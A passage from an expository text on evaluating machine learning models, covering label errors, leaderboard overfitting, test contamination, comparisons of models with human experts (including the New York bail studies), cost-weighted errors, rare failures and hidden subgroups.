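It also requires a benchmark on which strong models answer sensibly, and some tests are much worse. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three annotators check samples from twelve tests used for Icelandic. They found no valid items among 250 sampled from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The sample from WinoGrande-IS, which humans translated, had no severely flawed items. A third test used *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for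 the bird, for the country Turkey, although its makers said they had not used machine translation.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Even if every label is right, the highest test score among many models may be partly due to luck, and this problem gets worse if developers use each score to decide what to try next.

Competitions on websites such as Kaggle illustrate this. Competitors receive the test inputs without the labels, submit a list of predicted labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no items and a competitor submits 1,000 random lists. The scores will mostly lie within a point of 50%, and the best will be about 51.6%. The competitor then reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that each is slightly better than chance on this test, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each item. The combined list will score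 about 60%, although the same procedure would be right only half the time on new items.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. In the example, four times as many random lists would nearly double the false gain, from 10 points to 19. Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit and how precisely it reports scores. It also calculates the final ranking on a separate part of the test data, but this doesn't protect the public leaderboard.

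Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less by comparing each submission with the competitor's previous best and publishing a new score only if the error has fallen by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the step is two percentage points, almost none of the random lists will beat the first one by that much, so the competitor can't tell which lists were slightly better than chance and the majority vote is useless. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* bases the method on the principle that researchers care only about whether a model has beaten the previous best.

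The proof counts how much a competitor can learn. With a step of η, the published error can fall only about 1/η times, and each published score is one of about 1/η rounded values. All the possible sequences of feedback therefore lead to a limited number of submissions, and the limit for choosing from a finite set of models applies to them. With k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

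$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. The guarantee is still weak for small tests. With 1,000 submissions, 10,000 items and a step of two points, the worst-case error bound is about 20 points. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased, while the Kaggle method's scores quickly became inaccurate. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two methods' rankings did not differ statistically significantly.

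The Ladder is less effective if one competitor opens many accounts, because each account can reveal different information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than its step, a disadvantage when the best models differ by half a point.

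### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years. If they had overfitted those test sets, the newest models should have done much worse on new test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

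Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The newest models did not lose more than the older ones, however, as these ImageNet results show:

| Method | Original test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than modern networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
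| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The ranking of the models also stayed almost the same. On average, each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 to 1.7. If developers had been adapting their models to quirks of the old test sets, later gains should have been smaller on the new images, but they were larger.

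Chance can't explain the fall either, because it would rarely move a score on 10,000 images by more than a point. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how people select test images can therefore change accuracy by more than ten points without much effect on the ranking.

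Choosing models by test score did surprisingly little harm in these two cases. One possible reason is that researchers mostly try changes they expect to help on any images, unlike the competitor who submits random lists. The experiment is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because the new test sets were made with the same labelling procedures and may contain the same systematic mistakes. A model that had learned those mistakes would keep its advantage.

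### Test questions in the training data

Language models carry another risk because they train on large amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks and their answers are public online. If a test question was in the training data, the model may have memorised the answer, and its score then partly measures training error. This may have happened with the Qwen model that could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems.

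Wrong labels can help to detect whether test data have leaked into training, because a model that has memorised the test will repeat wrong labels that it would disagree with if it had worked out the answers. Land and Bikel measured how often reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, agreed with labels that their method had flagged as wrong. On tests of preferences, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It had trained on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have overlapped with the tests. Its developers might also have selected training data or model versions that gave good results on those tests. Land and Bikel could not check either explanation because the training data are not public.

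A model can learn the labellers' habits from the training set and apply them to new cases, so agreement with wrong labels doesn't prove a leak. The large ImageNet networks also matched many wrong labels on images they had not trained on.

Scores can also rise without any leak if developers choose training text that resembles the test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on four collections of text and tested them on ten benchmarks. Models did better on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training collection were closer to the benchmark's. The researchers then filtered one collection, keeping only the documents that brought its word frequencies closest to those of seven chosen tests. Accuracy on those tests rose as the selection became stricter, although the amount of training text stayed the same.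 Average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. A developer who selected data this way could report higher scores on the seven tests without having built a generally better model.

Test makers can withhold the answers, as the makers of CritPt do, or write new questions for each round of testing. Philippov and colleagues added a unique string of characters to their published data, so a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on the file. The string can reveal some leaks but doesn't prevent them, and a model that doesn't reproduce it may still have trained on the questions from another source.

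### Reporting a score when some labels are wrong

Developers can't usually correct a whole test set, but they can have experts check a random sample and report what difference the corrections make. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 items, and experts find wrong labels on 20 of 400 randomly chosen items, or 5%. Even without knowing the model's answers to those items, the developers can calculate a bound:

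$$\text{measured accuracy} - \rho \;\le\; \text{accuracy on correct labels} \;\le\; \text{measured accuracy} + \rho$$

where ρ is the share of wrong labels in the test. If ρ is 5%, the model's accuracy on correct labels is between 85% and 95%. It would be 85% if the model had matched every wrong label, and 95% if it had given the right answer to every mislabelled item. Because 400 items give only a rough estimate, ρ could plausibly be as high as 8%, which widens the bound to between 82% and 98%.

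The model's answers to the mislabelled items narrow this range. Suppose it gave the right answer to 14 of the 20, matched the wrong label on 3 and gave a different wrong answer to the other 3. Correcting the labels adds 14 correct answers and removes 3, a net gain of 11 in 400, or 2.75 percentage points. Adding this to the original score gives an estimate of about 92.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 90.7% to 94.8%.

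The experts have to check items that the model apparently got right as well as those it apparently got wrong. If they had checked only the apparent failures, they would have found the 14 gains but missed the 3 losses, and the estimate would have been 93.5%. They should also judge each item without knowing the model's answer, and follow a rule for handling disagreements that was fixed in advance. If the developers remove items because the experts can't agree on an answer, they should report how many they removed and what the score would have been with them included.

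When developers compare two models, they should calculate the interval for the difference on the same items, because the same items tend to be hard for both. On the corrected test of word meanings, GPT-5.5 scored 0.39 points higher than Claude Fable 5. Philippov and colleagues calculated a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.95 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. The interval accounts only for chance in which items were in the test, not for wrong labels among the 4,554 items that the lexicographers never checked. If 0.4% of those labels were wrong, the errors would affect about as many items as separate the two models.

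## Comparing models with human judges

Advocates of a learned system often argue that it doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the people who do the work now. That standard is reasonable, since rejecting the system leaves the human errors in place, but it is hard to apply. People differ widely in skill, and in many fields they also supply the answers researchers use to score the model.

### Formulas against clinicians

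Researchers compared experts with statistical formulas long before machine learning became common. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted between 16 and 20, depending on the criteria for inclusion. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several of these studies. In one, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors who had those two figures plus several more test results, an eight-page form and an interview did no better. In another, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a similar equation, and the other three were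 not significantly more accurate.

Ernest Burgess's study of parole gave a more mixed result. He looked back at 1,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 facts about each man favoured success. When this count predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could set aside cases they found doubtful, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

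Meehl was cautious about these results. Nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in education, and little was known about the skill of some of the clinicians. Some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they had used to fit it, so its score reflected training error. Meehl also doubted that the best clinician in a study fairly represented human skill, because that person might have been the luckiest of several mediocre ones.

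In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies. Meehl wrote in a later preface that no more than 5% of them found the clinicians more accurate. In the rest, the two methods often did about equally well, and Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. In medical diagnosis, the few direct comparisons have rarely found simple prediction rules superior to doctors' judgement.

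A formula can beat experts even if nobody has fitted it carefully. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with four kinds of weighted sum. The first imitated a judge, using weights fitted to the judge's answers. The second used random weights, except that each input counted in the right direction. The third gave every input the same weight. The fourth used weights fitted to the actual outcomes and was tested on new cases. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

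| Task | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The models that imitated judges did better than the judges themselves. Dawes argues that this is because a formula applies a judge's policy the same way every time, while the judge's own answers also vary with irrelevant circumstances. Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four tasks because the samples were small and the fitted weights overfitted them. According to Dawes, fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases for each input.

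Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. This applies when the formula and the expert have the same recorded information. An expert who knows something important that the records omit may do better than the formula.

A formula can also beat the judges and still be inaccurate. One formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with professors' ratings, compared with about 0.2 for the admissions committee's. A university dean objected that both correlations were low and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation was better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable.

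### How far experts disagree

In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues published a study in which 115 American pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three specialists 75% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a condition in which abnormal cells raise the risk of cancer. The three specialists initially examined the study's 240 biopsies independently and were unanimous on 75% of them.

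Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. In a 2017 follow-up study, Sara Jackson and colleagues had some of them examine the same slides again months later. The pathologists repeated their first diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% for atypia.

Judges can differ even more. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports extreme variation among judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign the cases at random. One study it cites, by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. The economist Mullainathan adds that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. The review also cites evidence that some judges are less likely to rule one way if they ruled that way in the previous case,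 as if a run of similar decisions had to be a mistake.

If two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two experts who disagree on 20% of such questions must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be higher, because both may have learned the same mistakes. Not every disagreement involves a factual error, however. Two asylum judges may believe an applicant to the same degree but demand different amounts of proof.

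### Scoring a model against an expert

Suppose an expert is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 85.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.95) and both are wrong in 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), so they agree in 86%.

If researchers treat the expert's answers as the truth, the model appears to be wrong 14% of the time, although its real error rate is 5%. A perfect model would score 90%, and a copy of the expert would score 100%. By this measure, no model can do better than the expert, and correcting one of the expert's mistakes lowers a model's score.

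Researchers can make the comparison fairer by scoring a second expert against the first in the same way. If the second expert is also right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the two experts would agree on only 82% of cases. The model's score of 86% would correctly suggest that it is more accurate than the second expert. But experts often share training and habits, so their errors may not be independent. If both experts were wrong about the same 5% of cases, they would agree on 90%, and the second expert would seem more accurate than the model despite being less accurate.

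In general, if the expert's error rate is e, the model's is m, and both are wrong in a share b of the cases, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e - m + 2b$$

because adding the two error rates counts the cases in which both are wrong twice, and in those cases they agree. Suppose researchers know that the expert is right 90% of the time and find that the model agrees on 86% of cases, but don't know b. If the model is right whenever the expert is wrong, its accuracy is 96%. If it repeats all the expert's mistakes, its accuracy is 76%. The same agreement is therefore compatible with a model much better or much worse than the expert.

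The cases on which the model and the expert disagree are more informative. In the original example, these make up 14% of the total. The model is right and the expert wrong in 9.5% of all cases (0.95 × 0.10), and the expert is right and the model wrong in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). The difference of 5 percentage points equals the difference between their accuracies. With yes-or-no answers, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't favour either. Researchers with a more reliable but expensive way to find the truth can therefore learn which is more accurate by using it only on the disagreements. To learn how accurate either one is, they would also have to check some of the cases on which they agree.

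### Panels, physical tests and later outcomes

The reference standard is whatever an evaluation treats as the truth. A panel of experts usually provides a better standard than one expert. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The table shows how the model and an expert from outside the panel would score against different standards.

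| Reference standard | Score of an outside expert | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| Majority of three experts | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Correct answers | 90.0% | 95.0% |

An expert on the panel would score 91.0% against the majority, about three points more than an equally skilled outsider, because the panel member's own vote helps decide the majority. Researchers who compare a model with individual panel members should therefore score each member against only the others. They should also be wary of dropping cases on which the panel disagrees. In the breast biopsy study, that would have removed a quarter of the cases, probably the hardest ones, and made everyone look more accurate.

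A physical test can avoid mistakes that all the experts share. If several radiologists and a model overlook the same tumour in an X-ray, a biopsy may reveal it. A biopsy still depends on human judgement, because a pathologist has to interpret the slide. Doctors also order biopsies mostly for patients they already suspect have cancer. If researchers include only patients who had a biopsy, they learn little about tumours that nobody suspected.

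Researchers can test experts' judgement by comparing it with a later outcome. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. A model trained on the severity ratings could have reproduced the doctors' ratings perfectly and still been useless for predicting survival.

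Outcomes take time, and they depend on what people do in the meantime. If a doctor correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and then prevents it with treatment, the prediction looks wrong. In Dawes's example of the opposite effect, a waiter who expects a poor tip serves the table less attentively and so gets one.

Records may also measure the wrong outcome. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the number of arrests depends partly on how much a district spends on policing. They place more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts can record without relying on the police.

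Some tasks have no physical test or later outcome to check a model against. *What do you prefer*, an article by No More Marking, a company that organises the assessment of school essays, describes checking an AI marker by comparing its decisions with teachers'. The company recommends that teachers make 10% of the judgements and AI the other 90%. Agreement with teachers is close to being the goal here, because a mark is meant to express what teachers value in writing. A claim that the AI marks "better than a teacher" could mean that it is more consistent or closer to the average of many teachers, but not that it is closer to a separate correct mark, because there isn't one.

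Even then, the AI's agreement with teachers may not last. Older marking systems favoured long essays because length and quality tend to go together, but pupils who know this can write longer essays that are no better. The company therefore argues for checking the AI against teachers continually instead of once.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In many jobs, the human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether the defendant appeared, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

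*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that US judges often set an amount of money that a defendant has to pay to go free, and defendants who can't raise it may stay in jail. Which defendants have labels therefore depends on their wealth as well as the judge's opinion of them. Lending and university admissions have the same problem. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants, and Dawes noted in 1979 that admissions studies could follow only the students who got in.

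Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but the judge sees signs in the courtroom that 40 of them are likely to flee and jails them. Of the 60 released, 6 miss court, or 10%. Of the 40 jailed, 20 would have missed court if released. A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with this record miss court 10% of the time. The correct figure for all 100 is 26%. Testing the model on other released defendants would not reveal the mistake, because the judge selected them in the same way.

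Researchers sometimes fill in the missing labels by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. In this example that assumption is wrong. All the other methods rest on assumptions that nobody can verify from the data, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which had led to a decision on release before trial. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the defendants whom judges had released, to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court from information such as the current charge and criminal record.

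The comparison relied on judges in the same courtroom and shift getting cases almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released some of the kinds of people whom the strict judges jailed, so their outcomes could be observed.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 700, and 120 miss court. Researchers know whether each of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants missed court, so they can test the model by having it jail the 200 with the highest predicted risk. If 90 of those 200 missed court, then only 90 of the remaining 700 did, compared with 120 of the 700 the strict judge released.

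This method can test a model that jails more people than the lenient judge, but not one that releases someone whom even the lenient judge would jail. To estimate what would happen if the model made all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes for some defendants. For those whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges knew that was not in the records, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

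In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could not have both reductions in full, because they are two ways of using the same improvement. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, so the first figure does not imply an equal fall in robberies and assaults. However, Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

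The study also found that strict judges, who jailed more people than lenient ones, drew the additional defendants from all levels of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk defendants facing minor charges and to treat low-risk defendants facing serious charges as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, the same pattern that Dawes had described almost 40 years earlier.

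### Whether the judges had other aims

The model predicted one outcome, but the judges may have cared about others. A judge who releases a teenager with a high risk of missing court may have estimated the risk correctly and decided that jail would do too much harm. Counting that decision as a mistake would confuse a difference in values with a bad prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the law restricted these judges to considering the risk of misconduct before trial, whereas sentencing judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. The reductions in violent crime and racial disparities also suggest that the gains did not come from neglecting either concern. However, the judges may still have considered other factors despite the legal restriction.

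Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the objection directly with the same records. They first calculated limits on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court if released. In the example with two judges, 180 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants missed court, and the 100 who stayed in jail might have added up to 100 more. Between 180 and 280 of a similar 1,000 defendants would therefore miss court if all were released. The strict judge's released defendants account for 120 of these, so between 60 and 160 of the 300 people the strict judge jailed would have missed court, or 20 to 53%.

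They then asked whether any reasonable set of aims could explain a judge's decisions. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards young defendants and tolerate a risk of up to 30% that they miss court. This judge would release every young defendant whose risk seems to be below 30% and jail the rest, perhaps using private information from the courtroom. If the judge's estimates are accurate, any group of young defendants the judge releases should miss court at most 30% of the time, and any group the judge jails would have missed it at least 30% of the time. If the data show that one released group missed court 40% of the time and one jailed group would have missed it at most 25% of the time, no level of tolerance towards young defendants can explain both figures, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

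Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who had decided the most cases, 243,118 in total. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes that neither private information nor the permitted aims could explain. They made these mistakes because they responded too little to differences in risk. The result held under several assumptions about which recorded characteristics, such as age, race or the seriousness of the charge, affected how much risk a judge would accept.

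The test would fail if judges acted on a characteristic that the records omitted and that also affected the risk. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail people with certain family circumstances, and those people might also be more likely to miss court. But the 20% is a minimum, because the test does not detect mistakes that some permitted aim could explain.

When a statistical rule replaced the judges who made systematic mistakes, the results were at least as good as theirs over a range of views about the costs of jail and missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when the rule replaced every judge, the result depended on how one weighed those costs. These estimates assume that courts follow the model's recommendations exactly, and they predate 2019, when New York changed its bail rules.

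They also concern models researchers built for the purpose, not the simpler tools courts use. One such tool is the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which the assessment's recommendations on cash bail had higher rates of misclassification and false alarms than the judges' own decisions.

### Which people, under what conditions

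Whether a model beats humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicted no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the workers' good performance was probably an artefact. The researchers told the workers after each case whether they had been right, whereas judges seldom find out so quickly. In studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The workers also saw a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to find those facts among police reports, statements and arguments.

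The range of human ability matters in face recognition as well. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study comparing six commercial and open-source systems with nearly 4,000 people. The systems' judgements of which faces looked alike were closest to those of the people who scored highest on a standard face recognition test. David Dobolyi, who led the study, said that an average person might be no better than a given system and that organisations should measure human reviewers' ability too. The systems also differed from one another, so a result for one doesn't apply to all six.

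A 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues covered 83 studies that tested generative AI on diagnosis. Grawitch (2026) reports in *AI Performs Good Enough* that the AI models were considerably less accurate than expert physicians and about as accurate as physicians still in training. The models' average accuracy was 52%. The studies had appeared by June 2024, and most tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since replaced both with several generations of much stronger models, so the meta-analysis is poor evidence about what current systems can do.

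Later in 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported a very different result. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or AI system had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. They judged the answers against the published diagnosis, which is a stronger reference standard than one doctor's opinion. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model, which newer models have since replaced, was right about 80% of the time, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%. However, the physicians were generalists and had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, all of which they could have used in their own practice.

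Using the best available specialist as the baseline can be misleading too. No More Marking argues that comparing a machine's average performance with that of exceptional or even average people is unfair, because a machine can handle many more cases at the same quality, while an organisation may struggle to recruit and train enough people to do the same. A system that is as accurate as a trainee but less accurate than a specialist might still be useful in a hospital that has only a trainee on duty at night, but it would lower accuracy if it replaced the specialist during the day.

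## What an average error rate leaves out

Even a fair comparison between a model and the people it would replace usually compares only their error rates, and whichever has the lower rate can still do more harm. An error rate doesn't show how much harm each mistake does, whom the mistakes affect, whether other systems make the same mistakes, or whether the rate will be the same next year.

### Misses and false alarms

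Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost C_FA. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a miss, with cost C_M. Each cost measures how much worse the outcome is than if the doctor had decided correctly. The expected cost is (1 − p)C_FA if the doctor treats the patient and pC_M if not. Treatment is better when pC_M is the larger of the two, which happens when

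$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for treatment is a 50% risk, which also gives the fewest mistakes. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The doctor should then treat patients with a 6% risk, although 94% of them are healthy.

The least harmful system may therefore make more mistakes in total. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine two tests for a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. One test detects 50% of the sick patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones. The other detects 95% and clears 50%. If 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, the results are:

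| Strategy | Misses | False alarms | Total mistakes | Cost if a miss equals 19 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 100 | 40 | 140 | 1,940 |
| Second test | 10 | 400 | 410 | 590 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |

The first test makes about a third as many mistakes as the second but does more than three times as much harm. Even treating everyone would do less harm than using the first test. The two tests would do equal harm if a miss were only four times as harmful as a false alarm.

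*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a more conservative one. Clinicians from different countries suggested choosing the advanced operation above thresholds that ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. Test data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much each outcome matters.

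At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, a miss counts as nine false alarms. ADNEX misclassified 184 of 894 women, or 21%: it missed 20 cancers and recommended advanced surgery for 164 women with benign tumours. The total cost was equivalent to 344 false alarms, compared with 460 if every woman had the advanced operation. Researchers often report this comparison as net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

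where t is the threshold and n is the number of patients. ADNEX's net benefit was 0.44, and advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model was useful at this threshold, but its advantage over a rule that needs no model was small.

Mistakes of the same kind can also differ greatly in size. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, write 20 programs for a 2016 statistics competition. Each program had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 artificial data sets. Three didn't run, and eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, and anyone who looked at their results would have rejected them. Another program's typical error was about three standard deviations,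 nearly four times what statisticians usually consider a large effect, and a user might not have noticed it.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test may contain no disasters simply because it is too small. If a system fails disastrously with probability q in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

If a system has a small failure rate q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test cases falls to 5% when qn is about 3. After n cases without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 cases without a failure, that limit is one in 1,000. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

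Drug researchers use this "rule of three" to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected some liver problems even without the drug, so they also planned to compare these patients with others who didn't take it.

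The rule applies separately to each group of patients. If a test of 3,000 patients found no failures but only 60 of them were children, the failure rate for children could be as high as 5%. The limit also assumes that testers would notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of no harmful events.

The cases must also be independent. If a self-driving car passes the same junction 3,000 times on sunny days, those passes provide much less evidence about its overall failure rate than 3,000 varied journeys would.

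Comparing a model with people is difficult for the same reason. If doctors make a certain fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, the model would have to handle about 30,000 cases without making it before a hospital could be confident that the model's rate is no higher.

### Hidden subgroups

An average error rate depends mostly on the largest groups of patients. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of the patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 30% of the rest. Its average error rate is 7.5%. A second model that misclassifies 8% of both groups has a slightly higher average error rate, but makes far fewer errors in the smaller group.

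Developers can calculate such differences for groups they have recorded, such as men and women. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied groups that the labels did not distinguish. One example was a network trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect several conditions, including a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

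The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a drain, the network could do well overall by recognising the drain. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. A warning would be most useful for untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening, and the network did worst on them.

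A second network, trained to find hip fractures, detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are those a doctor is most likely to need help with. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is imprecise, but the difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list important subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but they may leave some out. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, but they may overlook a rare one. An algorithm can sort the images into clusters that look similar to the network, so that experts can examine the clusters with high error. In images of collapsed lungs, clustering found a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% had them. It didn't separate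 the important groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical models can fail on groups that hospital records don't identify, such as images with marks left by a particular scanner. Reporting error rates by age and sex would not reveal those failures.

### Many systems with the same mistakes

Suppose three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten good applicants, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If each company rejects a different two, every applicant gets at least two offers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a person's chance of being failed by every available system matters as well as each system's average error rate.

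They then measured how often this happened with commercial systems on 11 data sets. On a collection of spoken digits, Microsoft's system was wrong 21.7% of the time, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

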